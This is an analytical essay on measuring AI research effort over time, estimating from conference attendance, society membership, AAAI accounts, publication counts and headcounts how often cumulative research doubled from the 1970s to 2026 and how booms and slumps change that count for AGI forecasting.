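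Researchers also had other sources of money. The April 1973 newsletter reported an eight-year, $100 million Japanese government programme to build machines that could recognise printed characters, pictures, solid objects, speech and sentences. On average, it would spend four times as much each year as ARPA's speech programme. Membership figures for an American society would reflect little of this Japanese work. The US National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying SRI to find moderately priced robot hardware for institutions that wanted to start AI research, and SRI had sent a questionnaire to about 250 universities and research institutions around the world.

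Staff lists from the main laboratories would be the best way to settle the matter. Counts of doctorates would be the next best, since a dissertation takes several years of nearly full-time research. The National Research Council compiled a yearly count of American dissertations in AI and related fields from 1956 to 1995. Its chapter doesn't discuss the 1970s separately, but it describes rapid growth in graduate enrolment at the main AI centres during the first decade of ARPA funding. Students who enrolled in the late 1960s would have been finishing their doctorates in the early and middle 1970s, and many would have been looking for research jobs.

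### Doublings during the 1970s

Funding affects the per-doubling count only by changing how much research people do. A researcher who moves from a military grant to a civilian one still contributes one researcher-year per year, as does one who spends more of the year writing interim reports. So a funding winter makes the two counts diverge only if it leads people to do less research than they would have at the earlier growth rate.

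Judging by the SIGART figures, that didn't happen to any great extent. If the number of researchers grew in proportion to SIGART membership, at about 19% a year, and the stock was near its steady state, R doubled about every 3.6 years throughout 1969–1978.

The attendance figures give a less regular picture. If the number of researchers grew 31% a year until 1969 and 6% a year after that, as the conference numbers would imply, R would have doubled 1.3 times between 1969 and 1973 and 0.8 times between 1973 and 1977. After any slump, doublings slow less than recruitment does. Even between 1973 and 1977, they would have come more than three times as often as at Davidson's typical growth rate.

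If a severe winter had cut research by half at the start of 1974 and kept it there for six years, R would have grown by 60% over that period, or about two thirds of a doubling, assuming it had been growing at 20% a year until then. Without the cut there would have been 1.7 doublings, so the two counts would have separated noticeably. But even this hypothetical winter, much harsher than any of the counts suggest, would have contained more doublings than six years of typical growth at 4.3% a year, which bring only 0.36 of a doubling.

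A better argument for the usual story is that research aimed at AGI may have shrunk in the 1970s while the wider field grew. Lighthill was content for the Council to fund automation and studies of the brain, but he wanted it to stop funding attempts at general machine intelligence. DARPA likewise moved toward projects with a military application. The choice of which research to count also affects the 1960s. American funding for machine translation dried up after a critical government report in 1966, and whether this interrupted the growth of AI research depends on whether machine translation is included. Membership lists and conference registers can't be used to settle that, since they record everyone who called their work AI or took an interest in it. For the broad field, which these figures measure, the per-doubling count kept running well ahead of its typical pace through the supposed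 winter.

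## The 1980s boom, the AI winter and the slow recovery, 1980 to 2011

AI went through an undisputed bust at the end of the 1980s. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered only in the early 2010s. If the number of researchers followed the same path, doublings of the cumulative effort R became rare, while the per-year count still added one trial a year. But the number of AI papers was growing by the late 1990s, and many who stopped attending conferences had never been researchers.

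### Expert systems and the bust

The boom began with expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' rules to narrow problems. Haigh, who denied that AI had a winter in the 1970s, describes what he considers the real one in another Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The most famous expert system, XCON, worked out how to configure the computers customers ordered from DEC. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Large companies rushed to set up AI groups, and start-ups sold them software tools and special workstations. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in 1985 at around $1 billion.

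Governments also added money. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which included work on computers that people could address in ordinary language, alarmed American politicians, partly because Feigenbaum campaigned to present it as an economic threat. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised Congress military applications and used self-driving vehicles as a test case. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

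At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the military programme would fail, the start-ups would close, funders would refuse anything connected with AI, and "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He thought this unlikely, but by the end of the decade much of it was happening. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance numerical computing. Companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its rules.

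Historians disagree about how long the AI winter lasted. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, while Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. Haigh points out that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak, and that no AI researcher won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Both are signs of low prestige, which can last long after a field starts growing again.

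### Who stopped attending

The dates for attendance come from Haigh's next Communications of the ACM column, *Between the Booms*. The longest series of figures for individual conferences is the work of the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects statistics on the field. AI Index (2018) charts seven large conferences, some of them from 1984 onward. (The version that Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) offers today begins in 2010, so it misses the winter entirely.)

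The attendance series has several weaknesses. Some organisers could supply only estimates, and attendance doesn't always reflect demand because organisers book venues more than a year ahead. IJCAI met only every other year until 2014, so AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) filled each gap with the average of the conferences on either side. Senator notes that AAAI held no conference in 1985 because IJCAI was in North America that year. Adding up the chart's figures therefore gives a 1985 total with no AAAI conference and a 1986 total with an IJCAI that never took place. This makes it less certain that attendance peaked in exactly 1986, but it can't explain a thirteen-year decline.

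A more serious problem is that conferences enter the series only when their records begin, although most have existed since the 1980s (AI Index, 2017). If the early totals omit conferences that were already meeting, the true fall may have been deeper and the recovery weaker than they appear in the combined figures.

Even complete and accurate attendance figures would be a poor guide to research in these years, because the boom had turned the conferences into trade shows. AAAI's first conference, in 1980, drew 1,000 people. Its 1988 conference had 5,588 paying attendees, plus 1,731 people staffing stands for 96 vendors. In AAAI's survey of attendees, 14% were research scientists and 8% were deans, professors or teachers, while 13% were managers and 10.5% were programmers or analysts.

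If those percentages hold for everyone who paid, about 1,230 attendees were scientists or academics, and attendance could have fallen by 78% without losing any of them. The true number of researchers was probably higher, because the published list leaves out about a quarter of the answers, which may include students, and some of the engineers must have done research too. Sorted by employer instead, 43% of attendees came from research, education and consulting. Even if all of them count as researchers, attendance could have fallen by 57% without losing any researchers.

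AAAI's accounts also suggest that the commercial visitors left first. The table compares AAAI's profit from its main activities before and after the bust, using its published accounts for 1987 and for 1992 (AAAI, 1993).

| Activity | Profit in 1987 | Profit in 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibits | $380,086 | $11,093 | −97% |
| Tutorials | $594,434 | $87,283 | −85% |
| Conference programme | $274,690 | $75,207 | −73% |
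| Memberships | $319,208 | $306,285 | −4% |

In March 1993 AAAI's treasurer reported that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" because industry had turned to other areas, and that membership had declined for two years. The decline is partly hidden in the accounts because the standard fee had risen from $25 to $40. Membership revenue in 1992 was $446,031, enough for about 11,150 people at the full rate. In 1987 the profit from memberships alone would have required at least 12,770 people, or nearer 18,400 if serving members cost as much that year as in 1992. Assuming a similar mix of students, libraries and foreign members in both years, membership fell by between an eighth and two fifths, a much smaller decline than the collapse of the trade show.

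Members aren't necessarily researchers, for the same reasons as in the 1970s. Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors moved to other areas of computer science in large numbers, or that universities dropped their AI courses. In 1991 the profession's model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. But grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdocs. They do much of the research in most laboratories, so the number of researchers could have fallen even if every professor stayed.

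### The growth in papers

Paper submissions to AAAI's conference kept growing after attendance peaked in 1986. The conference received 817 submissions that year, about twice the number in 1984 according to Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, who organised the programme. Submissions reached 926 in 1990, and AAAI's organisers needed their largest programme committee ever because of the "continuing growth of research activity". By 1992 submissions had fallen by almost a third, to 636, according to *AAAI 1992* (2023), an entry in ConfIDent, a database of academic conferences. ConfIDent's *AAAI 1996* (2023) gives 643 for 1996.

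AAAI had more and more competitors and may have lost papers to them. For example, it sponsored an annual conference on data mining from 1995, which became independent in 1999. Haigh says that by the early 2010s, AI researchers had spread across about a dozen conferences, instead of the two general ones that dominated the 1980s. The drop in AAAI papers after 1990 therefore overstates any decline in the field as a whole. But it still makes it likely that research suffered somewhat in the early 1990s, especially as papers at AAAI's separate conference on working applications also fell, from 30 in 1989 to 16 in 1993.

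Databases that cover many conferences and journals show strong growth, but they start late. The AI Index counted papers in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and found that the yearly number of AI papers rose more than ninefold from 1996 to 2016, or 11% a year, compared with 9% for computer science as a whole. A different count, in infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019), shows that peer-reviewed AI papers rose by more than 300% from 1998 to 2018, or about 7% a year.

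The two rates differ partly because sources disagree about which papers count as AI. The method that AI Index adopted in 2018 found about twice as many papers as its 2017 method, and a Chinese report found about twice as many as the 2018 method. A constant factor of two doesn't affect a forecast based on doublings, because it multiplies r and R equally. The gap between 7% and 11% does matter, because 25 years of growth produces a 5.7-fold increase at 7% and a 15.6-fold increase at 11%.

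Both counts also run several years past 2011, into a time of rapid growth, so their averages may be too high for the years before. The AI Index starts its count in 1996 because Scopus staff considered data from after 1995 the most reliable. The direct conflict with attendance therefore covers only about three years, from 1996 to 1999. For the decade before that, the best evidence of growth comes from South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh mentions this as a warning that the winter may have been largely British and American. He is probably right that it was milder elsewhere, but growth in one country isn't enough to show that the world total rose.

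### Research under other names

McDermott's forecast about renamed projects came true. During the winter, Senator writes, researchers avoided the term AI in their proposals and wrote about "machine intelligence", "decision support" or optimisation. Companies kept using rule-based programs but called them business logic, and rule processing became a standard feature of Oracle's database software. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that worry about a winter continued through 1993–95, when AAAI was trying to explain what the field was for.

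In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005) says that AAAI's founders tried out many alternatives to "artificial intelligence" in 1979, before the boom, because the term was controversial even among AI researchers. They kept it because they could not agree on anything better.

Renaming a project does not change R if the same people go on doing the same work, but it can change the proxies, because the researchers may join other societies and attend other conferences. It can also distort the Scopus count of 2017, which relied on a search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in titles, abstracts and keywords. If the phrase fell out of use and later returned, the count would show a decline and then a boom even if the amount of research had not changed.

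Neural networks are a harder case, because for many years AI researchers didn't regard them as part of the field. These programs learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units, without any rules from experts. In *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI* (2005), Alan Mackworth, then president of AAAI, admitted that the young field of AI had established itself by attacking and excluding rivals, including pattern recognition, neural networks and even probability theory.

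Many of the people who revived neural networks in the 1980s worked in psychology or engineering, and until recently they were more likely to call their subject machine learning than AI. Their main conference, now called NeurIPS, began in 1987 and by the 2010s had grown much larger than AAAI's. Haigh writes that in 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee, but few were interested. It was just as unclear whether speech recognition counted as AI. IBM didn't regard its statistical work on speech as AI, although ARPA had classed its own 1970s speech programme as AI.

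For forecasting AGI, it makes more sense to define AI research by its content than by its label. The deep learning systems of the 2010s descend directly from the neural networks of the 1980s, so it would be odd to count them and leave out the earlier work. But adding only the neighbouring fields that turned out to matter would rely on hindsight, so a forecaster who includes neural networks should probably also include other work on pattern recognition and machine learning, whether or not it succeeded.

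The boundary of AI research has to stay the same throughout, wherever it lies. Suppose that in 2011 AI has 1,000 researchers and 20,000 researcher-years of past work, while machine learning, counted separately, has another 1,000 researchers and 10,000 researcher-years. Together they have 2,000 researchers and 30,000 researcher-years, so R grows at 6.7% a year. A forecaster who adds the machine-learning researchers in 2011 but leaves out their past work will put R's growth at 10%. One who adds all their past work in that year will record a jump of 0.58 of a doubling that didn't come from new research. Including both groups from the beginning avoids these errors.

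### How a slump slows the doublings

A slump affects the per-doubling count much more after it ends than while it lasts. The simplest case is a field that stops growing without shrinking. If the number of researchers, r, has grown steadily at rate g, the cumulative stock of research effort, R, equals r/g. If r then stays constant, the field takes 1/g years to add another r/g researcher-years and double the stock. The next doubling requires twice as much work from the same number of people, so it takes 2/g years, and the one after that takes 4/g. In a field growing at 10% a year, the stock doubles every 6.9 years. After growth stops, the next three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years.

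If r falls at a constant rate d and never recovers, all the research still to come adds up to r/d researcher-years. Dividing this by the existing stock, r/g, gives g/d, so R can grow only by a further factor of

1 + g/d.

With g at 10% and d at 5%, R can at most triple, which is 1.6 doublings for the rest of time.

Most slumps end, however. A field might have 1,000 researchers, a stock of 10,000 researcher-years and steady growth of 10% a year. The number of researchers then falls by 5% a year for ten years before growth of 10% resumes. (All rates are continuous.) Only 607 researchers remain at the end of the slump, but the field has done 7,869 researcher-years of work during it. R has grown from 10,000 to 17,869, or 0.84 of a doubling. Without the slump it would have reached 27,183, or 1.44 doublings.

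So far the slump has cost 0.6 of a doubling. The table shows what happens after that.

| Decade | Growth in researchers | Doublings with the slump | Doublings without it | Total lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | −5% a year | 0.84 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| First after | 10% a year | 0.66 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| Second after | 10% a year | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.83 |
| Third after | 10% a year | 1.24 | 1.44 | 2.03 |

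The first decade of recovery brings fewer doublings of R than the slump. When the slump starts, 1,000 people are adding to a stock of 10,000, so R is growing at 10% a year. By the end of the slump, 607 people are adding to a stock of 17,869, and R is growing at only 3.4% a year. The stock growth rate h moves only gradually toward the growth rate of r, so it takes decades to get back to 10%.

The eventual loss is 2.16 doublings. When the slump ends, the field has 22% of the researchers it would otherwise have had, and it stays at 22% because the field grows at 10% from then on with or without the slump. The stock of research is still at 66% of what it would have been, because most of it dates from before the slump. As new research accumulates, the pre-slump research becomes a smaller fraction of the total, and the stock also falls toward 22% of what it would have been, which is equivalent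 to halving it 2.16 times. Only 28% of the loss occurs during the slump.

In general, a slump of T years eventually leaves the field (g + d)T/ln 2 doublings behind where it would have been, if growth later returns to its old rate and stays there. The field can catch up only by growing faster than that. At the old rate, the loss equals (g + d)T/g years of progress, or fifteen years in this example. These are the ten years of the slump plus the five the field then needs to get back to 1,000 researchers.

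### Doublings from 1986 to 2011

Applying this to AI requires guessing the stock in 1986. Attendance at AAAI's conferences grew from 1,000 in 1980 to 5,588 in 1988, or 22% a year, and SIGART's membership had grown at 19% a year in the 1970s. If research had also been growing at about 20% a year, the stock in 1986 would have equaled five years of research at that year's level. But interest in AI may have grown faster than research during the boom, and if research had grown at only 10% a year, the stock would have equaled ten years of research at the 1986 level.

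The table's three attendance-based cases assume that the number of researchers fell at a constant rate from 1986 to 1999, then rose at a constant rate, regaining its 1986 level in 2011. They differ in how low the number fell. The cases based on papers apply the growth rates of 7% and 11% to the whole period, although neither count begins before 1996. A middle case uses the fall in AAAI submissions from 817 in 1986 to 643 in 1996, then assumes growth of 7% a year.

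| Assumption about the number of researchers | Doublings, if the 1986 stock is 5 years of research | Doublings, if it is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at its rate before 1986 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Papers, 11% a year | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Papers, 7% a year | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| AAAI submissions to 1996, then papers at 7% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Attendance, low point at half the peak | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Attendance, low point at a quarter | 1.9 | 1.2 |
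| Attendance, low point at a tenth | 1.6 | 1.0 |

At Davidson's typical growth rate of 4.3% a year, 25 years bring 1.5 doublings. Counting by doublings could therefore make this quarter-century equivalent to between 16 and 79 years of typical growth. Whether research is measured by attendance or papers accounts for most of that range. How far attendance fell matters little, because even in the worst case the years just after the peak and just before 2011 contribute a good deal of research.

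With the smaller starting stock, R doubles more times than it would at the typical growth rate, even when effort is estimated from attendance. Most research was recent after the boom, so R was small compared with the number of people adding to it, and even a shrinking workforce could double it fairly quickly. If attendance fell to a quarter of its peak, R would have doubled 1.3 times by 1999, compared with 0.8 times at the typical rate. Over the next twelve years, while attendance rose 12% a year, R would have doubled only 0.6 times, slightly less than the typical 0.7. Doublings would have been slower than typical from about 1994 to 2007, so a forecaster who expected them to be slow while attendance was falling would be looking mostly at the wrong years.

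Attendance is probably the worse of the two proxies for this period. Most of the people at the 1988 conference were neither scientists nor academics, and AAAI's exhibits collapsed while its membership declined much less. Treating the whole drop in attendance as a loss of researchers therefore makes the fall in r look far too large. Paper counts overstate growth in the number of researchers if each researcher published more over time. If output per researcher rose by 2% a year, for instance, the 7% growth in papers would mean only 5% growth in researchers, and the 3.9 doublings would drop to 3.4. Assuming constant growth of 7% or 11% also ignores the fall in submissions after 1990 and the shortage of grants.

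The middle row, with two or three doublings, seems the most believable, though its first ten years depend on one conference. If it is about right, doublings came considerably more slowly during the winter than during the boom, but R still grew somewhat faster than is typical. A forecaster who relied on the calendar would have missed both the slowdown and the faster-than-typical growth.

The choice of proxy also affects the estimate of how fast R was growing in 2011, which is the starting point for later years. With the smaller stock in 1986 and a low point at a quarter of the peak, attendance implies growth of about 5% a year, while papers imply 8% or 11%. Attendance at large conferences then grew far faster than any of these rates, rising 3.76-fold by 2019, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*.

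## The surge since 2012: why cumulative effort lags behind researcher numbers

Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, rose from 1,452 in 2011 to about 35,000 in 2026, or 4.6 doublings. If the number of AI researchers grew in proportion, the cumulative effort R doubled only about 3.5 times. R grew more slowly because in 2011 it already included decades of research, much more than the field's few researchers could then add in a year. The number of papers grew much less than attendance, and a count based on papers gives fewer than two doublings. These figures cover only research by people, although AI systems now do some of the work.

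### How long faster hiring takes to show up in R

Suppose a field has long grown by 9% a year and then doubles its staff overnight. R immediately starts growing twice as fast, but it is no larger than it was the day before. If staff numbers keep growing at 9% a year, the expansion eventually adds one extra doubling to R, and the first half of that doubling takes 6.2 years.

A rise in the growth rate takes effect even more slowly, because on the first day the field has no more people than before. Let the number of researchers grow steadily at rate g1 until time 0 and at a higher rate g2 afterwards. If there are r(0) researchers at time 0, the stock is r(0)/g1. In the next t years they and their new colleagues add r(0)(e^(g2t) − 1)/g2 researcher-years. Dividing the current number of researchers by the sum of these two amounts gives the stock growth rate:

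h(t) = g2/(1 + (g2/g1 − 1)e^(−g2t)).

At time 0 this equals g1, and it approaches g2 as the exponential term shrinks. It is halfway between the two after

ln(1 + g2/g1)/g2 years.

For example, growth might jump from 9% to 21% a year at the start of 2012 (continuous rates of 8.6% and 19.1%). The halfway time is then about six years. A field with 1,000 researchers at the time of the jump has a stock of 11,604 researcher-years. Seven years later it has 3,798 researchers, more than twice the 1,828 it would have had without the jump. But it has added 14,676 researcher-years to its stock over those seven years, compared with 9,608 without the jump, so R is only 24% larger than it would have been.

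R has doubled 1.18 times, compared with 0.87 times if growth had stayed at 9%. Ignoring the lag and assuming that R grew at 21% from the first day would give 1.93 doublings.

| Years after the jump | Growth of R per year | Doublings of researchers so far | Doublings of R so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.9% | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 15.5% | 1.93 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 17.5% | 2.75 | 1.84 |
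| 20 | 20.4% | 5.50 | 4.39 |

After twenty years, R is growing almost as fast as the number of researchers, but it is still 1.11 doublings behind. If growth stays at 21%, the gap levels off at the base-2 logarithm of g2/g1, which is 1.15 doublings here. This is equivalent to a permanent delay of ln(g2/g1)/g2 years, or a little over four years.

Davidson describes the same effect in a note comparing a field that has always grown at 16% a year with one that grew at 11% until 2020 and 16% afterwards. Both grow at the same rate from 2020 to 2036, but the second goes through fewer trials because it starts with more past research per current researcher. By the formula above, its R doubles 2.97 times over those years, compared with 3.43 times for the first field.

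The lag also matters for estimates of how productive AI research has been. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 5.5 halvings. Davidson compared this with roughly one doubling of R, because he assumed steady growth of 11%. If growth instead jumped from 9% to 21% in 2012, each doubling of R brought 4.6 halvings. Using doublings of researchers instead of R would give only 2.8, making research seem much less productive than it was.

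A similar problem could affect Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without better hardware. It compares the rate of improvement in AI software with the growth of research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. When the number of researchers (r) grows steadily, cumulative effort (R) grows at the same rate, so either can be used. But if hiring sped up during the period, R grew more slowly than r, and the comparison makes research look less productive than it was. Correcting for this would strengthen Forethought's case that software progress could accelerate.

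### Estimates of growth up to 2019

Davidson wanted the growth rate of the number of AI researchers, ideally adjusted for quality, but found no source for it. His appendix instead collects estimates of different quantities over different periods.

| What the estimate counts | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest conferences | 2011 to 2018 | 21% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers | 20 years to 2018 | 11.4% |
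| AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers | 20 years to 2018 | 5.7% |
| AI publications in OECD data | 1980 to 2019 | 9% |
| AI publications in OECD data | last 10 years of the same series | 3% |
| Published researchers: 22,400 in 2019 | since 1956 | 13% |
| Researchers in a Tencent study: 200,000 in 2017 | since 1956 | 17% |

He also cites an unpublished article by the philosopher Toby Ord, which puts growth in the number of researchers between 3% and 12%.

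Davidson preferred the 11.4% growth rate for peer-reviewed papers, which comes from the 2019 AI Index report. The yearly number of these papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429, an increase of more than 750%, so the 7% a year implied by the report's announcement is probably too low. The 5.7% figure measures how much faster AI papers grew than scientific papers in general, so it isn't an estimate of AI's own growth.

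The 13% and 17% are averages over more than sixty years, so we can't tell from either whether growth sped up after 2012. Both assume ten researchers in 1956. Starting with twenty instead would reduce the 13% to 12%. The two recent headcounts are only two years apart and differ ninefold, but over such a long period this changes the average by just four percentage points. The 2019 headcount was 19% higher than the year before, which is one piece of evidence about recent growth.

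The estimates conflict most for the 2010s. If the OECD figures are right, publications grew by about 11% a year from 1980 to 2009 and then by only 3%, while conference attendance was growing at 21%. These last two rates differ by a factor of seven, but the growth in cumulative research they imply differs much less. R doubles 0.74 times between 2012 and 2019 if growth is 11% until 2009 and 3% afterwards, and 1.18 times if growth jumps from 9% to 21%. The gap is smaller because the stock of research is younger in the OECD case, so even a nearly constant workforce can increase it quickly, whereas in the other case the stock is older and the new researchers need time to add to it.

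Davidson's choice of a twenty-year average was sensible, even though attendance was growing almost twice as fast as that when he wrote, because the growth of R depends on many years of past hiring. A long average is therefore usually a better guide to it than the latest rate. He assumed that growth had been constant since 1956, which avoids the lag. If growth had jumped from 9% to 21% in 2012, R would have been growing at 15.5% a year by the start of 2019, close to the 16% he used for his high estimates.

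### Papers, conferences and people by 2026

The number of AI publications has kept growing, but without a surge like the one in attendance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average rise of 8.8% a year. The rise in 2024 was only 6.3%. By then AI accounted for 40.9% of computer science publications, so it can't keep outgrowing the rest of the field for many more decades unless the definition of computer science changes too.

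Publication counts miss much of what companies do. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. If researchers have moved from universities to companies that publish less, the number of researchers has grown faster than the number of papers.

Figures from the main conferences point to faster growth. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That is 18% a year. ICLR, another of the three major machine-learning conferences, received 19,797 submissions for 2026, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by root. Adding the two numbers would count some papers twice, because researchers can send a paper that one conference has rejected to the next, and NeurIPS rejected about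 three quarters of its submissions in 2025.

The number of accepted papers rose even faster in the last year. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 and 7,896 in 2026. ICML, the third major conference, accepted 6,352, and ICLR accepted 5,355, according to *NeurIPS 2026*, an article by Sokolov and Kogan (2026) for the AI cloud company Nebius. If NeurIPS accepted the same share of submissions in both years, it must have received about 32,000 submissions in 2026. But organisers can accept a larger share, particularly when they have more space, and the 2026 conference had sites in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

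Headcounts would avoid most of these problems if there were a consistent yearly series. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries in its chart add up to about 523,000. The data company Zeki identified these people from papers, data sets and models, but did not cover China. China published more than twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2024. If Chinese researchers published as many papers per person as American ones, including them would add another 540,000 people, roughly doubling the total. This is a very rough estimate, since 39% of the papers have no known country.

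The 523,000 can't be compared with the 22,400 published researchers of 2019. Combining them in one series would imply growth of 69% a year, nearly all of it due to a wider definition. In 2025, NeurIPS alone used 21,921 technical reviewers (NeurIPS, 2025), almost as many as the 2019 headcount for the whole field.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a still broader definition. It estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, more than twice the number of American authors and inventors in the Zeki data. CSET includes people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools in other jobs. An engineer who deploys an existing model for a bank may count without doing any research. Many of the 519,000 contribute nothing to R, and their number could grow quickly as companies adopt AI, even if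 the number of researchers stayed level.

CSET also found 331,445 American job postings for AI development in 2025, about a fifth of all such postings since 2010. This is evidence of strong demand, but postings measure attempts to hire, and a company may advertise a job only to replace someone who has left.

National figures can also change when researchers move abroad. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That slows the growth of the American workforce, but researchers who stay in India or Germany still add to the world total.

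Staff numbers at the leading laboratories would matter most to a forecaster who thinks AGI will come from one of them. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. But these companies' total employee numbers are a poor measure of their research effort because they include sales, legal and support staff.

Even very fast growth at these laboratories might not change the world total much. Suppose they have 20,000 researchers and that number grows by 50% a year, while the number of other people in the 21 countries' count, 503,000, grows by 9%. The total then grows by 10.6%. If only the laboratories' research counts, 50% growth eventually doubles R every 1.7 years. But a forecaster who counts only that research must also leave out most of the university research of earlier decades.

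### Counting the doublings since 2012

Conference attendance is especially useful because it is available for every year. NeurIPS reports its attendance from 2010 to 2025, and Sokolov and Kogan give about 35,000 for 2026. We can count doublings from these figures by assuming that each attendee represents the same number of researchers every year, whatever that number is.

The calculation also needs a starting stock for the end of 2011. If research had previously grown at 9% a year, the total through 2011 was the research done in 2011 times 1 + 1/1.09 + 1/1.09² + …, which sums to 1.09/0.09, or about 12.1. Multiplying this by the 2011 attendance of 1,452 gives a starting stock of 17,585. The calculation then adds each later year's attendance.

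The 2020 and 2021 conferences were entirely online. Attendance jumped to 22,823 in 2020, then fell to 17,091 in 2021 and 15,390 in 2022. The number of researchers probably did not rise and fall like this, so the table replaces the two online years with values that grow steadily from 2019 to 2022.

| Year | Attendance | Total at end of year | Growth of total | Doublings since end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
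| 2011 | 1,452 | 17,585 | 9.0% | 0 |
| 2012 | 1,676 | 19,261 | 9.5% | 0.13 |
| 2013 | 1,994 | 21,255 | 10.4% | 0.27 |
| 2014 | 2,581 | 23,836 | 12.1% | 0.44 |
| 2015 | 3,852 | 27,688 | 16.2% | 0.65 |
| 2016 | 5,231 | 32,919 | 18.9% | 0.90 |
| 2017 | 8,008 | 40,927 | 24.3% | 1.22 |
| 2018 | 8,648 | 49,575 | 21.1% | 1.50 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 62,575 | 26.2% | 1.83 |
| 2020 | 13,752 (estimate) | 76,327 | 22.0% | 2.12 |
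| 2021 | 14,548 (estimate) | 90,875 | 19.1% | 2.37 |
| 2022 | 15,390 | 106,265 | 16.9% | 2.60 |
| 2023 | 16,382 | 122,647 | 15.4% | 2.80 |
| 2024 | 19,756 | 142,403 | 16.1% | 3.02 |
| 2025 | 26,382 | 168,785 | 18.5% | 3.26 |
| 2026 | 35,000 | 203,785 | 20.7% | 3.53 |

R doubles 3.53 times from the end of 2011 to the end of 2026, and 1.42 of those doublings come after 2020. At the typical growth rate of 4.3% a year, 3.53 doublings would take 58 years.

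Attendance grew in two bursts, by about 32% a year from 2011 to 2019 and by 29% a year after 2023, with growth of only 6% a year in between. R grew far more slowly than attendance in the first burst, but almost doubled between 2019 and 2023 while attendance rose by 26%. By 2026 R was again growing more slowly, at about 21% while attendance rose by a third. Over the six years after 2020, the periods of faster and slower growth roughly cancel, and R doubles about as many times as attendance does.

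Most of the uncertain inputs matter little for the period since 2020. If research had grown at only 5% a year before 2012, the starting stock would be 30,492, and the number of doublings since 2012 would fall from 3.53 to 2.83. The number since 2020 would fall only from 1.42 to 1.28, because by then most of the stock came from the years after 2011. Using the actual online attendance for 2020 and 2021 would change the two numbers to 3.61 and 1.33. If the 2026 attendance was 30,000 instead of 35,000, each would fall by less than 0.04.

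A bigger problem is that NeurIPS attendance may not represent the whole field. It rose ninefold from 2011 to 2019, while combined attendance at large AI conferences rose only 3.76-fold, according to AI Impacts. NeurIPS probably drew researchers away from other conferences and attracted people from outside research. Total attendance at the major conferences Stanford HAI tracks was 101,120 in 2025, with NeurIPS accounting for 26%. That total counts a person once for each conference they attend, so it can also grow when the same people attend more conferences. Our World in Data adds that online and hybrid formats can raise participation and make different years hard to compare.

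The next table shows how much the count depends on the proxy. For publications, it assumes 8.8% growth up to 2024 and 6.3% in each of the next two years, with the stock in steady state at the start. The combined row spreads the 3.76-fold rise at large conferences evenly over the eight years to 2019, then uses the growth of NeurIPS.

| Proxy for the number of researchers | Doublings of R, 2012 to 2026 | Doublings of R, 2021 to 2026 |
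|---|---|---|
| Typical growth, 4.3% a year | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| AI publications | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Large conferences to 2019, then NeurIPS | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| NeurIPS attendance throughout | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Publication counts give half as many doublings as NeurIPS attendance in both periods. The true number probably lies between the publications and combined rows, at about 1.8 to 2.6 doublings since the start of 2012 and 0.7 to 1.1 since the end of 2020. Publication counts omit a growing amount of company research, while the combined row relies on NeurIPS attendance alone for the last seven years. Even the lowest figure is twice what typical growth would have produced.

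The proxies also imply different current trends. Judging by attendance, the number of researchers is growing faster than R, so R's growth will speed up if hiring continues at this rate. Publication counts instead suggest that r's growth has slowed to about 6% a year while R is still growing at more than 8%, so R's growth is about to slow.

### Duplicated work and less experienced researchers

Some of the newcomers' work may duplicate what others are already doing, in which case effective research is r^v, with v between 0 and 1. If v is 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to do twice as much effective research.

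Davidson leaves v out of his calculations because he thinks it slows AI research and a typical field by the same proportion and therefore cancels out.

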